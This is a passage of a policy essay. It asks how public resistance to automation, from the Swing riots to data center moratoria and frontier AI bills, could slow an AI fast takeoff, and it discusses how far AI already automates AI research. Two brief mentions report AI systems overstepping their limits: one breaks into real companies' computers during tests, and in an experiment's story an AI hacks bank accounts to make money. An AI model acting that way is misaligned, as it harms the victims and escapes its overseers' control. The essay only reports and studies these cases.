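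An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions, with some people becoming more supportive of intervention and others less so. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings about automation and jobs. The findings reduced people's concerns but shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions, depending on what they had believed before.

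### The Swing riots

English farm workers, by contrast, attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had been their main winter work, and a machine powered by horses or water could finish months of it in weeks. Between the summers of 1830 and 1832, about 3,000 riots broke out across the countryside. According to a summary by the researchers Bruno Caprettini and Joachim Voth, quoted by Conversable Economist (2019), laborers mainly destroyed threshing machines, but they also burned farmhouses, drove out the officials who administered poor relief and sent threatening letters signed by the mythical "Captain Swing".

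In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) collected data on where farmers had adopted the machines to find out whether the machines caused the unrest. Places with more machines had more riots, but something else might have led to both the adoption of machines and the riots. For example, landowners who treated their workers harshly might also have been quick to buy machinery.

The researchers therefore used the share of heavy soil in each parish to predict where machines would spread. Heavy soil suits wheat, the main crop the machines threshed, and nobody chose a parish's soil in response to unrest. Parishes whose soil favored the machines had more riots. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots, as long as soil didn't affect riots in some other way. It might have, since wheat-growing villages may have had less winter work of other kinds.

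The machines were one of several causes of the riots. The American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020) also mentions a poor harvest, revolutions abroad and enclosure (the fencing off of common land that villagers had used). Caprettini and Voth found less rioting where workers could get other jobs and more where enclosure had made them poorer. Whether a machine led to a riot could therefore depend on what else people had to live on.

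### What the robots lacked

Threshing machines and factory robots are both physical and both replaced workers, but threshing machines led to riots, while factory robots led to lower voter turnout. Something other than physical form must explain the different reactions, which seriously weakens the idea that people resist AI when it takes a physical form.

Laborers who lost work to a threshing machine could easily see who was responsible and what to do about it. The machine stood in a barn or farmyard in their village, and they knew the farmer who used it, because he was usually their employer or a neighbor's. A small group with hammers could break the machine in one night, and in the following weeks the farmer would have to pay people to thresh by hand.

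An industrial robot works inside a factory, out of public view. Managers at a head office in another state may decide to buy it, and the company may hire fewer people instead of dismissing anyone, as Amazon can with its warehouse robots.

The two groups also had different options. English farm laborers in 1830 had no vote, so they couldn't show anger or resignation by voting or staying home. American workers could vote, but most had no union and faced long prison sentences for wrecking a factory. Harsh penalties alone don't explain why nobody smashes industrial robots, though, because English courts also punished the rioters severely, hanging 19 and sending nearly 500 to Australia.

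The two studies also measured different things. Chugunova and colleagues counted only votes, and an area could have both fewer voters and more protests. But in European surveys from 2002 to 2018, workers at higher risk of automation were about six percentage points less likely to have voted and about two points less likely to have protested, which makes that combination less likely.

Data centers are more like Chinese imports than factory robots in that their opponents can demand a remedy that is familiar and easy to explain. People who oppose imports can demand a tariff, and people who oppose a data center can demand that the county refuse a permit. A bank's customers have no such remedy against its chatbot, so they may consider it inevitable however much they dislike it.

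This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies of robots and imports didn't include data centers, and none of the experiments described so far changed whether people believed they could stop a machine and then measured whether they tried.

### Experiments with generative AI

More recent experiments suggest that people worry about AI and want governments to act, but few will do much about it themselves. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation.

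The researchers also offered participants three real Change.org petitions, one optimistic about the technology, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43% of all participants said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. Not all of those signatures are evidence of a backlash, since 52% of signers chose the balanced petition and 12% the optimistic one. Many people fail to follow through on intentions of any kind, so the study would have been more informative with a petition against a local data center for comparison.

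Political messages changed opinions more easily than they led to action. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points. Optimistic or balanced statements lowered willingness to sign any petition by about three points. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians had said so little about AI. The messages in the study also brought people with different views closer together, which made AI a poor issue for a party that wanted to set itself apart.

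Another survey suggests this could change. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. Their beliefs already split along party lines. A politician who campaigned on slowing AI down would therefore have an audience, even though a single message in a survey didn't mobilize people.

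In a study of 2,440 American adults, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang warned some participants that AI would cause major job losses, giving the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), the earlier dates generally didn't cause more concern than the later ones. Overall, the warnings made people more concerned about unemployment but didn't change their support for limiting automation, retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income.

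Messages about a person's own work may have more effect. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and others showed workers videos of a language model doing the most common task in their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), Golin and Rauh found that American workers who feared losing their own jobs to robots or AI were more inclined to join a union. This fits Ladreit's finding that people who feel personally safe don't change their policy views.

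Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025), in *Rage against the machine*, studied 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Those who got help from generative AI felt no more at risk than the others, and they became more positive about the technology and less willing to limit it. People who use a tool for help may overlook a threat that becomes obvious when the same tool does the whole job. Workers usually first encounter software as a helper, which could be one reason they resist it less than a robot brought in to replace them.

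Researchers collected the data for the Menon and Zhang study in March 2024 and for the Battiston study in late 2024, ScienceBlog reports. Opposition to data centers and workers' fear of losing their jobs to technology have grown since then, so people might react more strongly to the same messages now.

### Blaming a program

If people blame AI itself for a harm, they may blame the companies behind it less. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. This gap is unsurprising because the user had asked for nothing illegal. The story also gave participants no developer to blame, and it was about theft rather than layoffs.

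People seem to be less outraged by an algorithm than by a person who does the same thing. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and his colleagues found in 2022 that participants were less angry when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less likely to hold the company responsible. The main reason was that participants didn't think an algorithm could be prejudiced. *How Humans Judge Machines* also found that people judged humans more harshly than machines for unfair treatment, and offers a similar explanation based on intention.

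But the book also reports that when an organization delegates work to AI, responsibility tends to move up the chain of command. If a chatbot replaces a team whose manager made decisions, for instance, people may blame the chief executive instead of the manager. This weakens Veilleux-Lepage's argument that algorithms leave nobody to hold accountable, although an executive in another city is harder to confront than a manager in the building.

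The law may also force people to hold a human or a company responsible. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes an experiment in which mock jurors first divide the fault for harm involving generative AI, then learn that they can't assign any legal fault to the AI. The experiment examines where they move the AI's share. If they move it to the developer, the developer is no worse off for their having blamed the AI first, but if they move it to the victim, the developer benefits.

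### Comparing a robot with a program

The experiments by Zhang, Ladreit, and Chugunova and colleagues compare automation with other causes of job loss, or with no stated cause. They don't compare a robot with software that does the same work, so they can't show whether a machine provokes people more when it has a body.

An experiment could test whether a machine's physical form by itself makes people angrier about layoffs. Participants would read about a hotel that dismisses 12 receptionists. In one version, a robot at the front desk checks guests in, and in the other, guests use an app. The number of layoffs, the money saved and the quality of service would be the same in both versions.

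The experiment should also vary the other likely causes separately. Some participants would read that a named local manager made the decision, and others that an unnamed head office did. Some would read that the city council must approve the change next week, and others that the change needs no approval. Half the robots would work in the lobby and half in a back office, to separate the effect of being physical from the effect of being visible. If the council vote raises participation equally for the robot and the app, software draws less protest mainly because it gives people fewer chances to stop it.

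Researchers would need to measure what participants do, such as whether they write to a council member, because few of the people who promised to sign a petition in the Battiston study actually signed. This would make the experiment expensive. If 3% of people act in response to the app and 6% in response to the robot, researchers would need about 750 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 4% act in response to the robot, they would need about 5,300.

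## How far resistance could slow a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff would combine at least four processes, and the public has very different amounts of control over them:

- AI takes over AI research inside the companies that build it, using computers they already have.
- Companies add more compute.
- Employers use AI software to do office work.
- Robots, automated factories and driverless vehicles spread.

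Opponents have so far succeeded mostly against new data centers and driverless cars. In most forecasts, a fast takeoff begins with AI research, which no protest has stopped.

### Research on existing computers

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has studied what it calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software, the better software does more research, and progress speeds up without much new hardware.

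Whether AI software progress speeds up depends on how hard new improvements are to find. Suppose that each time researchers double their total effort to date, the efficiency of AI software doubles *r* times. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers, software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if *r* is greater than 1.

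If *r* is 1.2, each doubling is 11% quicker than the last. If the first takes three months, five doublings fit into a year, and the same computers can then do work that would once have needed 32 times as many. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling is 19% slower than the last, and the year's gain is only about ninefold. Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 that, once AI can fully automate AI research, there is about a 60% chance that it will fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it will fit more than ten years into one.

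A shortage of compute could slow a fast takeoff, because AI research needs computers both to run the AI that comes up with ideas and to test those ideas. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to try to measure how easily research labor can replace compute, and got opposite answers depending on how they treated the largest experiments. This matters to opponents of data centers because denying a company more compute slows its research only if labor can't replace that compute.

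*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with three colleagues in April 2025, describes a takeoff month by month. During 2027, AI automates coding and then research at a fictional company, and by the end of the year it far exceeds human ability. Thousands of people protest in Washington, but a small committee of company and government officials decides whether to continue.

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. It also made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasting model, because a company has to train a new AI system before it benefits from many software improvements. The group assumes in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing it down, so the forecasts leave out the effect of resistance.

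### How much research AI already does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July 2026 records. Claude investigated how staff and AI had done them, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

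Having Claude grade Claude is an obvious weakness, and the share of tasks automated doesn't measure the speed of research. If the remaining tasks take as long as before, automating 26% of the work may speed up research only modestly.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding vary widely. In surveys cited by the AI Futures Project, Anthropic employees estimated that AI sped up their coding by a factor of 1.25 in September 2025 and four in April 2026, though the earlier group were heavy users. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought the true figure at leading companies was about two. A study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

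METR later got unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Most of the evidence behind this disagreement is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

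An American company doesn't need a permit to let AI do its research, and outsiders may not know how much of that research AI does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world can't see inside frontier AI companies, and promises to give several outside organizations access to its systems. These organizations would verify its safety practices and report incidents, which would help the public learn that a takeoff had begun, but they would have no power to stop it.

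The company's own researchers are better placed to object because it still needs them to supervise Claude. But a walkout would cause less disruption as Claude leads more of the work.

### New compute and the construction delay

Suppose a 12-month takeoff begins on July 1, 2028. Kokotajlo expected companies to reach Automated Coder around then, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

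If a data center takes 18 months to build, any that opens during the takeoff must be under construction by the end of 2027. A county that refuses a permit in August 2028 blocks a building that could not have opened before February 2030, eight months after the takeoff ends. Opponents who want to limit compute during the takeoff therefore have to block construction in 2026 and 2027, before they can know when the takeoff will happen.

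This makes the fights of 2026 more important than similar fights in 2028 would be. But they will still have little effect on compute if developers build elsewhere, and even a permanent loss of 5% of capacity would delay compute growth by only a few weeks.

A national order that also stopped work on unfinished buildings would take effect much faster. Suppose capacity doubles every 10 months and the government halts all construction at the end of September 2028, three months into the takeoff. By the following June, capacity would be 46% lower than it would otherwise have been, provided nobody built the data centers abroad instead.

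The delay depends on how much research relies on new compute. If software efficiency improves 32-fold in the year regardless of the order, as in the example with *r* at 1.2, better software would make up for the missing computers in about a month and a half. If progress requires ever larger experiments, the order could make the takeoff very slow. An order to switch off computers that researchers already use would slow research more directly. If research effort is proportional to compute, switching off half of them would roughly double the time each improvement takes.

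### How quickly office work could change

Even if AI research accelerates, its effects outside the field may come more slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). Factories took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adapt to AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

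Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. The two sides disagree about what happens after an AI company makes a breakthrough, so averaging their dates would not settle much. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless something such as AI improving itself makes future effects very different from past ones. Even then, he doubts that any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

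Binder (2026) expects faster adoption in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. An AI that can do everything a remote worker does would be more like a new supply of skilled labor than a new machine, and employers already know how to assign work to people. He also notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

Recent business surveys partly support both views. At the past year's pace, the share of American businesses using AI would rise from about a quarter to only about a third in another year. But a business that already uses AI can get a much better model in an ordinary software update. For example, a bank that approved a chatbot in 2024 may never meet again to decide whether it should do harder work.

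Public resistance would have the most effect where a rule already limits what AI may do, as with therapy in Illinois. Elsewhere, customers, managers and the need to reorganize would probably slow adoption more than protesters would.

### Robots and factories

Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for a period in which AI and robots build more robots and factories, which build more of both. Davidson and Rose Hadshar described its likely stages in 2025. At first, AI would direct human workers and make them far more productive. Later, robots would replace those workers, and robot factories could reproduce themselves about once a year.

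Binder estimated a similar speed from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and the economy reinvested its output in more machines. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

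Those speeds apply only once the economy has enough robots. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, starting from today's economy. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production has been doubling about every three years and can't rise far above its current trend until new factories open. Supplies of one precision part limit humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times the current rate. A 12-month takeoff would probably end before robots had changed most physical work, even if nobody objected to them.

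Resistance would lengthen an existing delay. Binder doubts it could do more, because the profits from automation would be enormous and a project that one state refuses would move to a neighboring state. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with him, puts growth at roughly one doubling a year even with heavy regulation and describes restraint as unstable when countries compete.

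His argument works better for factories, which can ship robots anywhere, than for robotaxis, which have to be where their customers are. A state's legislators may face pressure to change the law if a neighboring state is richer, but the law applies until they change it.

### What each lever could do in 12 months

The speed of past decisions gives a rough idea of what opponents could achieve if they started on the first day of the takeoff.

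| Lever and recent example | Time to adopt | Further time to an effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing robotaxi law: New York | None | None | None |
| Regulator's order: California's freeway ban on Waymo | Under a week | None | Under a week |
| Emergency federal order: Claude Fable 5 | Days | None | Days |
| Union contract: East and Gulf coast ports | 8 months | None | 8 months |
| Federal law against an app: TikTok | 7 weeks | 9 months | 10½ months |
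| State law on software: California's companion chatbots | 8½ months | 2½ months | 11 months |
| Local moratorium on data centers | One meeting | 1–2 years | 1–2 years |

New York's robotaxi law would slow a takeoff the soonest because nobody would have to do anything. Even a car that drove better than any human would need permission that the state doesn't give. California's order was almost as quick, coming within a week of the freeway incidents, because the DMV already controlled Waymo's permit. By contrast, the dockworkers' union took eight months to get an approved contract after talks broke off, although its existing contract banned full automation.

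Companies got much more time to prepare for the laws on software. California legislators introduced the chatbot bill in January 2025, the governor signed it that October, and it took effect the following January. Congress moved faster against TikTok in 2024. President Biden signed the law seven weeks after its sponsors introduced it, but it gave the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, nine months to sell. The deadline therefore fell about 10½ months after the bill's introduction, and President Trump then delayed enforcement further by postponing it repeatedly.

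A governor can stop permits for large data centers in a day, as New York's did. This would affect compute only a year or more later, because construction on the stopped projects has not started.

The federal government's order about Fable 5 is the only example in the table that quickly restricted a leading AI model, but it concerned who could use the model. A similar order in 2028 might stop a company from selling its newest AI while still letting the company use it for research. To slow the takeoff itself, officials would have to restrict that internal use, and they would need to know enough about it to write the order.

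Elections would also be slow to affect this takeoff. Americans would vote for a president in its fifth month, and the winner would take office in the seventh. Even a candidate who promised on the takeoff's first day to stop it would have less than half the year left to do so.

### Masley's case against the backlash

Andy Masley, the blogger who doubts that local bans reduce compute much, is also very worried about the dangers of advanced AI. He considers the data center backlash neutral to somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he stresses that he is unsure. He thinks bans mostly burden ordinary users while companies keep training more dangerous models. He adds that people who use AI less will have a worse idea of what it can do.

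The economist Schrager, in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth*, calls state control over data centers largely an illusion because projects blocked in one state will be built in another. Noah Smith, also an economist, thought the same when only states like New York had moratoria, but Texas's pause made him less sure (*Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, Noahpinion). If nearly every state imposed a pause, developers would have nowhere in the country to go.

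Masley fears that voters will consider a candidate who wants to ban data centers tougher on AI than one who wants strict rules for AI companies. A politician who supports a data center moratorium may then get credit for doing something about AI, leaving less demand for rules on the models.

He also objects that calling AI a useless waste of water may keep people from considering that its capabilities could make it dangerous. He adds that it is easier to find out where companies train their most advanced models while the training requires a few enormous campuses. If opposition pushes companies into many smaller buildings or other countries, regulators will find the training harder to monitor and may have no authority over it.

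Other writers expect local fights to build support for national laws. Schneier and Sanders share Masley's fear of distraction but call opposition to data centers a starting point for state regulation, taxes on AI computation and publicly controlled AI. People who meet at a zoning hearing have each other's contact details and some experience of winning, which a later campaign could use.

The Love Canal campaign suggests that a local fight can lead to national law. In 1978 residents of Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, found that they were living on a chemical dump and began campaigning to get out. In December 1980 Congress created the Superfund program to clean up such sites. But the law took more than two years, and it dealt with the same problem the residents had. Opponents of a noisy data center might never take an interest in rules for AI models.

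Masley's argument assumes that public attention to AI is limited, while the coalition argument assumes that protest increases it. The Annenberg surveys offer a limited test. Opposition to local data centers rose sharply between spring and summer 2026, but support for more AI regulation didn't change. Over that short period, the backlash neither reduced nor increased demand for regulation.

### The 2026 elections and the federal bills

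The November elections showed that opposition to data centers could spread from towns to states. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that all ten Ohio cities and villages voting on restrictions backed by the group Conserve Ohio approved them, several with more than 70% of the vote. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine won their races for governor after calling for a statewide pause. Gina Hinojosa won in Texas after calling for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions. Georgia Democrats also took control of the commission that regulates the state's electric utilities.

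Georgia and Texas matter much more to the supply of compute than Maine does. If both stopped construction, developers would find it harder to move their projects, and Masley's relocation argument would be weaker.

Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides statewide and national races. Voters were also worried about prices and corruption, and Democrats did well almost everywhere. The winners' promises on AI mostly concerned data centers. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wants to end their sales tax exemption, which would raise developers' taxes without limiting what their AI can do.

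At the federal level, a group of political committees funded by AI investors and executives spent millions of dollars but achieved little. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that groups favoring AI safety did better and that strong legislation had become much more likely. But it found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

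Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI by December 4, as Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
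- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, advanced software would face a veto point much like the one Waymo faces in California. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing research inside companies, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it was signed. The president would have to sign it by January 2027 for those measures to start by July 2028.

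These bills count against the strong version of Masley's fear, since legislators also made serious proposals on AI models in the busiest year for moratoria. Bernie Sanders, the best-known supporter of a national data center moratorium, also introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI, so he evidently doesn't see the moratorium as a substitute for such a ban.

The proposals are weaker support for the coalition argument because they concern dangerous models, and there were other reasons to worry about those in 2026, including AI systems that broke into real companies' computers during tests. Congress might have considered the same bills even if nobody had protested against a data center. None of the bills had become law, and President Trump could veto any that passed before he leaves office in January 2029, halfway through the example takeoff.

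### What could change the balance

Sudden mass layoffs could make software as easy to oppose as a building. If a large employer laid off 20,000 people in a day and named AI as the reason, those workers would know whom to blame and could find one another. Narayanan warned AI researchers that simply accepting the automation of their own work would provoke an even stronger political backlash.

A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, and in a fast takeoff that need may not last long. Hollywood's writers held out for 148 days in 2023, when no AI could have written the shows. Contracts and licensing laws in place before a takeoff would help workers more than a strike during one.

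A major accident or attack could bring restrictions within days, as the freeway incidents and the security concern about Fable did. Officials could act quickly in both cases because they already had the legal authority. But after an accident involving one company's model, officials may restrict only that model, and users can switch to another.

Under a national moratorium, developers could not move a project to another state. Smith supports limits on AI's physical resources in the long run, but he warns that bans in most states would cut off the main source of American economic growth and put many people out of work. Voters might turn against a moratorium if a recession followed.

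Building abroad would weaken all of these efforts. But other countries have their own risks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued in April that events in the United Arab Emirates, like those in Maine, had undercut the industry's assumptions about where it could safely build. A company already short of time may also be reluctant to start again on another continent.

Federal law could also remove veto points that opponents now have. Schneier and Sanders report that the Trump administration has signaled it is willing to override states' objections to AI infrastructure and to use federal land for it. Congress has been more protective of the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and none of the three frontier AI proposals would override stronger state laws. Members who want to protect state rules on chatbots might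 still agree to limit a county's power over a data center.

### Fast software and slow construction

Partly because of resistance, AI could transform research and office work within a year or two while streets, factories and power lines change much more slowly. An accountant might lose her job to software in a city that still bans robotaxis.

Some people would welcome the slower physical change. Binder argues that governments have long needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need helped make governments accountable. Robots could end that need, so delaying them would give people more time to secure political rights that don't depend on their labor. Smith has a different reason to limit physical growth. He thinks the owners of AI might one day bid up the price of energy until many people can't afford enough of it, and suggests reserving some natural resources for human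 use.

Others would see slowing physical AI rather than software as a mistake, because software could take people's jobs before robots had made houses or food any cheaper. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons. A delay in one country could therefore leave it weaker without making the world any safer. People would also go without useful machines, including cars that might crash less often.

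If AI spent several years designing better robots and factories that nobody was allowed to build, much of the delayed construction could happen at once when the restrictions were lifted. Whether the delay was worthwhile would depend largely on how governments had used the extra time.
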